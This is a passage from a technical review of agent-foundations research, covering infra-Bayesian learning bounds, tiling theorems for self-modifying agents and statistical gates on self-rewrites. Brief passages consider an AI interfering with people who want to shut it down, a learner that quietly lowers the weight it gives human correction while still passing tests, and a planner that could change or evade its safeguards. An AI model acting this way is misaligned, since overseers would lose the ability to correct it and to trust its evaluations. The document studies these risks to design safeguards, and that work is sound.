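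> y ∈ α ⊆ h(x).

The prediction has to include what happens and exclude whatever the true hypothesis excludes. Kosoy proved that for any hypothesis class with finitely many possible observations, the best learner's mistakes over N rounds stay below a constant, grow as √N, or grow in proportion to N, up to logarithmic factors. In the usual theory, where each hypothesis allows one observation per situation, √N growth does not occur.

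The difference comes from mistakes that the learner cannot detect. Suppose that one of n witnesses always answers yes, while the others may answer either way. A learner that predicts "yes or no" for the consistent witness is wrong every time, but no answer reveals the mistake because every answer fits the prediction. If it instead predicts "yes" for each witness until that witness says no, it may make n − 1 mistakes. With ordinary hypotheses, a learner facing n possibilities need make no more than about log₂ n mistakes. The theorem also assumes that one hypothesis is true without exception.

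### The cost of computing the choice

Incomplete models were meant for agents that cannot compute everything about their environment, but neither Kosoy's 2024 bound nor the general 2025 bound limits the computation that the learner itself needs. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) gave an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and has Õ(√T) regret when the arms and the outcomes each form a ball and both the reward and the hypotheses' equations are linear.

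The learner represents what it has seen with an ellipsoid, which starts small and grows as outcomes appear in new directions. The first version plays each arm for a block of fixed length, then enlarges the ellipsoid if the average outcome falls outside it. Each enlargement increases the volume by a constant factor, so the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of the block length. This gives a regret of order T^(2/3). The improved version adds up how surprising the outcomes are and ends a block when the total reaches a limit. Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly by themselves. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T.

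Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard. One change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the general form of the triangle in Kosoy's example. This limitation matters because the distributions over any finite set of outcomes form a simplex. Allowing the arms to form an arbitrary polytope or using a more complicated form of equation also makes the problem NP-hard. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem in which that step is easy but learning is still hard.

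### An agent that runs

Aryal and colleagues implemented an infra-Bayesian agent for problems without a changing state. An infradistribution contains infinitely many a-measures, but the program stores only those that can be the worst case for some reward function, much as one can store a polygon by listing its corners. The update maps corners to corners, so the list does not grow. At every step the agent computes the worst-case value of each policy in a fixed set, follows the policy with the highest value, and updates on what it observes.

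In their first experiment, Aryal and colleagues checked their agent against an ordinary Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits. They gave their agent a single a-measure containing the same hypotheses and prior as the Bayesian agent. With the same random seeds, the two agents made identical choices throughout, as the theory requires.

In the second experiment, the agents knew only that arm 1 paid with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change arbitrarily at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2, which paid with a probability of at least 0.4. Its loss compared with the better arm was therefore at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per step. A Bayesian agent whose prior favoured arm 1 could lose up to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 per step.

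The comparison depends on that choice of prior. Aryal and colleagues gave their Bayesian agents a prior that puts all its probability on one corner of the permitted region. They acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior over the region would also pick arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent learns nothing here and stays with arm 2 even if arm 1 gives higher rewards for thousands of steps.

This also explains why regret in the implementation grows in proportion to time, while Kosoy's bounds grow as √N. Aryal and colleagues measured regret against the best policy for the actual environment. The agent in the second experiment has no regret by the infra-Bayesian definition, because it earns at least the best reward that its hypothesis guarantees.

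### Newcomb's problem with the rules supplied

For Newcomb's problem, the transparent box always held \$1, and the opaque box held \$10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. The predictor read the agent's policy and was right with probability α. The two definite policies are then worth

> taking only the opaque box: 10α
>
> taking both boxes: 10(1 − α) + 1 = 11 − 10α.

Taking one box and taking both have equal expected payoffs when the predictor's accuracy, α, is 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box when the predictor was more accurate than this and both when it was less accurate. Aryal and colleagues report that the same method finds the best policy in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game, including cases where the best policy is randomized.

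Value-based learners fail on such problems because they can settle only on ratifiable policies. This agent avoids that by comparing whole policies, but it is given all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start and learns nothing from its observations. Its calculation also involves no worst case, so any program that computed the expected reward of each policy would give the same answers, as would evidential decision theory. The experiment therefore confirms that the software can represent a predictor, but does not test whether an infra-Bayesian agent would discover one.

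### The trap bandit

In the last experiment, the agent does learn. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is which, but has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always take the action with the highest expected reward.

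| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The Bayesian agent with the badly wrong prior keeps pulling the trapped arm, usually until a catastrophe occurs. Thompson sampling hardly helps, leaving a catastrophe rate of 0.645. A Bayesian agent with the right prior does exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent, which needs no prior about the risk.

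In mostly safe worlds this caution leads to high regret. The figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of a trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. A regret of 39.6 then means 99 pulls of the worse arm, each adding 0.4. The agent learns which arm gives a reward more often and avoids it, because in a risky world that arm would be the trap. Since it hardly ever pulls that arm, it never collects the evidence that the world is safe.

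A Bayesian agent takes the risk only if it gives the risky world a probability q below 4%, because it expects 0.7 − 10q from the higher-reward arm and 0.3 from the other. If it considered both kinds of world equally likely, it would avoid the trap and give up the same reward in safe worlds as the worst-case agent. The experiment is good evidence that worst-case reasoning protects an agent from a confident mistake about a rare disaster. It is weaker evidence against Bayesian agents in general, since a moderately cautious prior gives the same protection.

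### Rounds that start afresh

These results make more progress on self-reference than on the other original questions. Kosoy and Pathak consider the grain of truth problem still open, despite advances with reflective oracles. An agent that uses a partial hypothesis about its opponent does not need to solve that problem. There are now known rates at which an agent can learn such hypotheses and, in one special case, a fast algorithm.

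The regret rates can also apply to problems with predictors. An action in Appel and Kosoy's framework may be a whole policy for one episode, so a hypothesis can let the outcome depend on that policy. If Newcomb's problem is repeated with a predictor who reads the policy for each episode, it becomes a bandit with one arm per policy. Nobody has yet run an infra-Bayesian agent that learns the rules of such a game.

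None of the tasks involves a successor, and the theorems do not cover that case. Murphy may remember earlier rounds, but each arm has the same credal set in every round, so a bad choice never lowers what the agent can guarantee itself later. Even in the trap bandit, the agent can change arms after a catastrophe. But a successor that keeps control would end the sequence of rounds. IUCB acts on the most favourable hypothesis it has not ruled out, so in the delegation example with candidate successors X and Y, it would hand control to one of them on the first day.

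## Tiling without proofs and statistical tests of self-modification, 2024–2026

The regret bounds of 2024–2026 apply to an agent that runs the same program in every round. In 2025 Demski and colleagues returned to the case where an agent can change the program that makes its later decisions. They asked the original tiling question about agents that maximize expected utility instead of proving that their actions are safe.

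### Trustor and trustee

The theory treats each moment of decision separately. One moment, the trustor, may be able to change what another, the trustee, will do. The trustor trusts the trustee if it prefers none of the available changes to leaving the trustee alone. An agent tiles if its earlier moments trust its later ones. The two moments can also belong to different agents. A person deciding whether to rely on an AI is a trustor, and so is an AI that could interfere with people who want to shut it down.

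A policy gives an action for every observation, including the agent's memories. A self-modifying action fixes which actions the policy gives at certain other observations. Suppose a robot expects someone to offer it a bribe in the afternoon, and it would accept with its current wiring. Its policy is therefore to rewire itself in the morning so that it will refuse. This action has a counterpart in which the robot makes the same motions with its soldering iron but leaves its wiring unchanged.

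The effective policy, eff(π), replaces every self-modifying action in π with its twin and includes the forced actions directly. Under eff(π), the robot only appears to rewire itself in the morning, but it still refuses the bribe in the afternoon. An observer could not tell π and eff(π) apart.

Any tiling theorem has to exclude environments that reward agents just for rewriting themselves. Demski and colleagues therefore assume that the environment is fair, in the sense that only outward behaviour matters:

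> If eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then π₁ and π₂ have the same expected utility.

The first theorem is that an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself. UDT 1.1 is the version of updateless decision theory that picks the whole policy with the highest expected utility under the agent's prior. For any self-modifying policy π, eff(π) contains no self-modification, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). Therefore π and eff(π) have the same effective policy and, by fairness, the same expected utility, so the agent does not strictly prefer π to eff(π).

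The theorem allows ties, so the robot might still rewire itself but would gain nothing by doing so. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) had reached a similar conclusion about agents that consider the effects of self-modification and judge the future by their current utility function. Both results assume that the agent knows what each modification will do.

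Demski and colleagues did not find their first theorem very satisfying. The agent in it chooses every action in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision, whereas the Vingean principle requires trust in choices that the agent cannot yet predict.

### Choosing one action at a time

UDT 1.0, the earlier version, comes closer to this. When it receives an observation, it picks the action with the highest expected utility under its prior, while remaining uncertain about how it responds to other observations.

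Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose twice between a red and a green button, with no memory of the first choice. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to its other self pressing green, pressing green is worth 10q and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q). It therefore presses red whenever q is below 1/3, even though pressing green both times would earn more, which gives it a reason to rewrite itself.

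The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good as the agent's own action. Under this assumption and fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues call the assumption bold and unjustifiable, because it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.

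The third theorem reaches the same conclusion by having the agent reason about how it will decide. Let m be an action at one decision that forces the action c at another, and let m̂ be its harmless twin. Write E(a) for the expected utility if the agent takes a at the first decision, and E(a, b) if it also takes b at the second. In the following lines, a ranges over actions that do not modify the agent:

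> 1. E(m) = E(m̂, c)
> 2. ≤ the highest E(a, b) of any pair
> 3. ≤ the highest E(a, "my second action is the one from the best pair")
> 4. = the highest E(a, "my second action is the one my decision rule selects")
> 5. = the highest E(a).

So m is no better than the best action that leaves the agent unchanged. Line 2 follows from the meaning of "highest", and the other lines need five assumptions.

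| Assumption | What it requires | Its role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited Self-Modification | m changes only one other decision, and c does not modify the agent further | gives a single c to consider |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | forcing c is worth the same as taking m̂ and then choosing c freely | line 1 |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | the agent expects at least the value of the best pair from a second action that it knows only as "the one from the best pair" | line 3 |
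| Action Coordination | the second action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair | line 4 |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | the agent is certain that it will follow the UDT 1.0 rule | line 5, where the condition adds nothing the agent did not know |

This result respects the Vingean principle. In the morning, the robot needs to know only that it will choose by a rule it endorses, and that this rule will lead to an action at least as good as any it could force on itself then. It does not need to know whether it will accept the bribe.

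### Two doubts about the third theorem

Faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption. Even if the agent does not know which action it will choose, it must estimate that action's value as highly as if it did. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The assumption serves much the same purpose as the statement that a proof-based agent could not prove, "if b is provably safe, then b is safe". Both let the agent rely on a later choice because of how it will make that choice. Löb's theorem does not rule out the probabilistic assumption, but nobody has shown that an agent with limited computing power can satisfy it.

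Their other doubt concerns agents that learn. They expect that future theorems can allow much larger self-modifications than a single forced action, but not unlimited ones. The consequences of a permanent modification never end, so the agent can never finish observing them and therefore cannot learn from experience whether the modification was good.

This matters for regret bounds, which depend on the agent discovering its mistakes while it can still correct them. Suppose an agent's program earns 0.5 per step, and a permanent rewrite is available. Under one hypothesis the new program earns 1 per step forever, and under a second it earns 1 per step for a thousand steps and then nothing. The agent's observations are the same under both until the thousandth step after the rewrite. If it rewrites itself immediately, its regret approaches 0.5 under the second hypothesis as γ approaches 1. If it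 never does, its regret is 0.5 under the first. No policy can bring both below about 0.25, so the class is not learnable.

An agent that could reverse the rewrite would lose little by trying it. An irreversible rewrite is a trap, and Delegative Reinforcement Learning avoids it only if the advisor already knows enough to do so.

A rewrite can also disable learning. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, give the example of a learner that responds to task rewards and to human correction. If it gradually reduces the weight of correction to zero, the same amount of correction has less and less effect, but the learner may keep improving at its task and may pass tests of its present behaviour. They argue that a safe agent must remain correctable as well as behave acceptably now.

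### Why Demski left the Löbian approach

Demski has lost interest in tiling results that work around Löb's theorem. He thinks that probabilistic results can be strong enough while using devices that look less suspicious. He also thinks that expected utility describes how agents act better than a rule that demands a safety proof for every action. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system, prove that these properties tile under the most reasonable assumptions possible, and check what happens when those assumptions are not exactly true.

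He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, but hopes to use Payor's lemma there instead of Löb's theorem. The lemma states that if T proves □(□P → P) → P, then T proves P. The proof starts from the tautology P → (□P → P), which lets T prove □P → □(□P → P). By assumption, T also proves that □(□P → P) implies P, so it proves □P → P. It therefore proves □(□P → P), and hence P.

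One reader suggested avoiding the problem by keeping the top level of the learning algorithm fixed while letting the rest of the system become very powerful. The reader tentatively placed Kosoy's work in this category. Demski asked how anyone would become confident that such a system was not improving itself more deeply, since a learning algorithm that nobody fully understands might contain agents with their own plans for self-improvement. He thought a theorem about what the system converges to would not help much, because interesting learning systems take too long to converge. This objection also applies to regret bounds, unless they give useful rates at realistic horizons.

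### Updateless agents that are still thinking

To get a more realistic theorem, Demski and colleagues want to combine updateless decision theory with logical induction. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, so an agent that keeps the commitments it would have wanted to make at the start may keep ones that make no sense.

They illustrate what they want with a version of counterfactual mugging. A coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks for \$10. If it lands tails, Omega pays \$100, provided the agent would have paid on heads. The agent first sees some practice tosses. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance q of heads, and pay if 100(1 − q) exceeds 10q, or q < 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent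 might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay.

An updateless agent already uses new information when nothing in the problem rewards ignoring it. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat conclusions it reaches by thinking the same way, so that a poor starting point does less harm.

This requires something that can play the part of an observation when an agent has only been thinking. The natural candidate is the agent's whole list of beliefs on a given day. But a sentence that states the whole list is longer than any sentence the inductor has yet priced. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed **Bayesian logical induction**, which adds probabilities for these long sentences. They must satisfy

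> today's price of φ = Σ_Q (probability that tomorrow's list is Q) × (price of φ in Q).

If the inductor assigns φ a probability of 0.6 today and tomorrow's list of probabilities will assign it either 0.9 or 0.4, the list with 0.9 must have a probability of 0.4 today, since 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. The change in φ's probability is then an ordinary Bayesian update on learning tomorrow's list.

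The construction is too permissive because it allows an inductor to be certain that its prices will never change, in which case every change has a probability of zero. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions on the long sentences would give a version of UDT 1.0 that tiles, but they have not proved it.

### Rewrites that destroy the ability to learn

Other researchers judge each proposed rewrite by evidence and ask what that evidence can guarantee. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* studies an agent that may change its own hypothesis class. It defines the agent as able to learn if, for any desired accuracy, some number of examples is enough, whatever distribution they come from.

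The answer depends on the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of yes-or-no predictors is. It is the largest number of examples for which the class contains a predictor for every possible combination of answers. The main theorem is:

> The agent can learn if and only if the union of all the classes it could ever reach has a finite VC dimension.

The first version of the work applied the limit to each class separately, which is not enough, and the revised version corrects this. Suppose an agent always keeps one predictor, a finite list of the cases in which it answers yes, and each rewrite replaces the list. Each class then has VC dimension 0, but the union of the classes the agent could reach contains every finite list. That union can fit any data, so a good fit doesn't show that a predictor will be right about new cases.

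The agents in this model adopt a change only after proving that it immediately raises their utility, but a valid proof of this does not show that the change preserves their ability to learn. Suppose utility includes a small bonus for flexibility, and there is always a rewrite that raises the VC dimension by one and fits the present data no worse. Every such rewrite provably raises utility, so the agent adopts them all and loses the ability to learn.

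The proposed remedy, called Two-Gate, accepts a rewrite only if the new class stays inside a family of limited VC dimension and the new predictor does clearly better on held-out data. Let R be a predictor's true error rate, R̂ its error rate on the held-out data, and ε a limit on the difference between them for every predictor in the family. The second condition is

> R̂(new) ≤ R̂(old) − 2ε − τ,

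where τ is a safety margin. It follows that

> R(new) ≤ R̂(new) + ε ≤ R̂(old) − ε − τ ≤ R(old) − τ.

If ε is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, the agent replaces a predictor with a measured error of 0.30 only if the new one has a measured error of at most 0.25. The old predictor's true error is then at least 0.28 and the new one's is at most 0.27, so the rewrite lowers the true error by at least 0.01. Because ε applies to every predictor in the family, the risk of a mistake does not grow with the number of rewrites. The agent can reuse the same held-out data, provided it fixes the family and margins before seeing the data.

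In one of the first version's experiments, an agent with the limit ended with a test loss of 0.350, compared with 0.409 for an agent without it. But the agent cannot keep improving indefinitely under the rule. If the true error starts at 0.30 and no predictor in the family does better than 0.10, the agent can accept at most 20 rewrites with a margin of 0.01. More data would justify a larger family, which would allow further progress.

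The theorem assumes that all examples come independently from one fixed distribution, which is rarely true of an agent that acts. It also assumes that the agent cannot weaken the gate, so either nobody may change the gate or every change must preserve the same limit. If the agent may change the gate, it again has to approve a successor to the mechanism that approves changes.

### An error budget for rewrites

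In 2013 a commenter asked what could make the risks of successive rewrites shrink fast enough for their total to stay small. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides a mechanism by requiring stronger evidence for each successive test.

The designer chooses a total risk δ. Before the kth test, the system sets aside a part αₖ of it, and the test must have at most this chance of accepting a change that is no improvement. Then

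> P(the system ever adopts a non-improving change) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ.

One choice is αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)). With δ = 0.05, the first three levels are 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042, and the infinite series adds up to 0.05. The tests need not be independent, and each proposal may depend on everything that happened before it.

As the tests become stricter, the number of comparisons they need grows slowly. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and a change improves the average by 0.05, about 9,500 paired comparisons give the first test a 90% chance of accepting the change, and the thousandth test needs about 25,000 for the same chance.

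Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that chooses how finely to divide an interval when computing integrals. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each. A system that adopted whatever looked better on eight sampled problems made at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of runs. With the error budget this never happened, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the method needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate for each change also allowed no non-improving changes, needed fewer comparisons than the error budget and did very slightly better.

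In synthetic tests, the budget reduced the share of runs with errors from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. Almost all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect. The stricter tests also rejected more of the useful changes, which lowered final performance. When useful changes were small, the system adopted about 0.3 of them per run instead of 1.3.

They also trained an image classifier in stages. The first proposed change raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 sampled comparisons, and the system adopted it. The system rejected the next proposal, which had looked 0.4 points better in development but showed no gain in the test. These two decisions show that the procedure runs, but they are too few to establish its error rate. Wu and colleagues no longer count several positive results from 2025 as certified improvements.

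The guarantee covers only the average score that the designer chose to measure and does not limit rare catastrophic losses. The evaluator, the test data and the budget accounting must also lie outside what the system can change. Schmidhuber's original design, which relied on proofs, had no such boundary. According to *Goedel Machines*, the machine could replace even its axioms or its utility function if the new ones were provably better by the standards of the old.

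Long chains of rewrites face a further limit. Wu and colleagues proved that if tests have a fixed maximum number of yes-or-no observations, the expected total number of adopted changes is finite. The system therefore almost surely stops changing at some point, but the bound is far too loose to predict when.

### Agents that rewrite their own tools

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, apply similar tests to agents that keep the same language model but rewrite the prompts, code and tools around it. These agents usually learn from failures, so a change may fix the failed tasks and spoil others. Let Z be the share of tasks the agent fails, L the contribution of the failed tasks to the change in average reward, and δ a limit on the average change, up or down, on the other tasks. Then

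> overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ.

If an agent fails 20% of its tasks and a change raises the average reward on those by 0.3, then L is 0.06. If δ is 0.05, the other tasks can lower the overall average by at most 0.04, so the change raises it by at least 0.02. Cai and colleagues proved that such guaranteed gains add up over a series of changes, even if later changes depend on earlier ones.

The rule also creates a ceiling on performance, above which no change can pass. An agent that succeeds at 95% of its tasks, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, can gain at most 0.05. If δ is 0.05, the rule has to allow for a loss of 0.0475 on the other tasks, and measurement error accounts for the remaining 0.0025. Measuring each change's actual losses, instead of assuming the largest allowed, raises the ceiling. Cai and colleagues also constructed a case that a test of present performance does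 not detect, in which an agent makes one good change and can then no longer generate any change that would pass.

A self-modifying agent poses a more basic difficulty because it influences the data used to judge it. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, reviews guarantees from several fields and finds that they assume data, evaluators or program libraries that the learner does not produce. The guarantees may still hold when self-modification violates this assumption, but nobody has proved it, and Sengupta leaves this as an open conjecture.

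In the same work, Sengupta tested the agent on 52 real software bugs. The additional mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another, in a single run each. Sengupta left out the statistical gate for changes to the agent's own code because it took too long, so the gains come from better search and checking of solutions and are not evidence that the gate works.

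### Cheaper proofs and Löb's theorem

Amin, by contrast, argues for requiring proofs. A small, trusted checker can verify a proof regardless of who wrote it, and language models now write both changes and proofs. Amin's example is a programming language with a stack of interpreters, where each level can modify the one below. One proposed change lets a program call a number as a function that multiplies it by its arguments, so (2 3 4) gives 24. The system accepts this change because it comes with a proof in Lean, a proof-checking program, that existing code keeps its meaning, so (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

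According to Amin, researchers retreated from programs that could freely rewrite themselves because they had no practical way to check the changes. Such checking is now becoming practical at scale.

Löb's theorem does not block proofs like the one in Amin's example, because each concerns a particular program and a particular property, and a checker verifies the whole proof before anyone relies on it. The Löbian obstacle concerns a successor that will act on proofs nobody has written yet. Finding proofs faster does not remove this obstacle, because Löb's theorem limits which statements can be proved.

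Suppose a system is replacing its proof checker with a faster one. It can prove that the new checker accepts only what the old one accepts, so people who trust the old checker can trust the new one. But the system cannot prove that either checker accepts only true statements. If the new checker uses stronger axioms, it no longer accepts only what the old one accepts, so even the comparison between them fails.

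The rules Amin's system uses to accept changes can themselves be changed, but only with the approval of the level above. This resembles the chain of systems T₀, T₁, T₂, in which each could verify only the one below it. Amin lists the theory of such repeated self-reference as an open question.

### One rewrite under three kinds of assurance

Suppose an agent buys supplies for a company and must never spend more than an approved limit. It fills 70% of orders, and it considers a new planner that would fill 75%. The new planner would also decide on all later rewrites.

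| Assurance | What it could establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof | the planner never exceeds the limit on any order | whether it fills more orders, which depends on suppliers |
| Tiling theorem | the agent has no motive to force particular purchases on its later self | whether this planner works or is safe |
| Statistical test | the planner fills more orders on average, with at most a 2.5% chance of adopting it if it does not | rare failures, and what happens if conditions change |

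If the planner overspends once in a million orders, 9,500 test orders have only about a 1% chance of revealing it, whereas a failed attempt to prove the spending limit might lead directly to the fault. The higher success rate, however, is easy to test and almost impossible to prove, so a designer could require a proof of the spending limit and a test of the success rate.

The tiling theorem addresses whether the agent would want to change its later decisions at all, so it does not help with this choice. Its fairness assumption gives no value to a faster planner that buys the same things, and its third version covers only rewrites that force a single action.

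That question becomes important once the new planner controls later rewrites. The designer can require it to keep the existing proof checker, or the existing test and error budget. Either requirement works only as long as the planner cannot change or evade the safeguard, and the designer cannot tell from a record of filled orders whether it would try. A tiling theorem could give a reason to expect that it would not, but so far only for an idealized agent that already knows how good its future choices will be.
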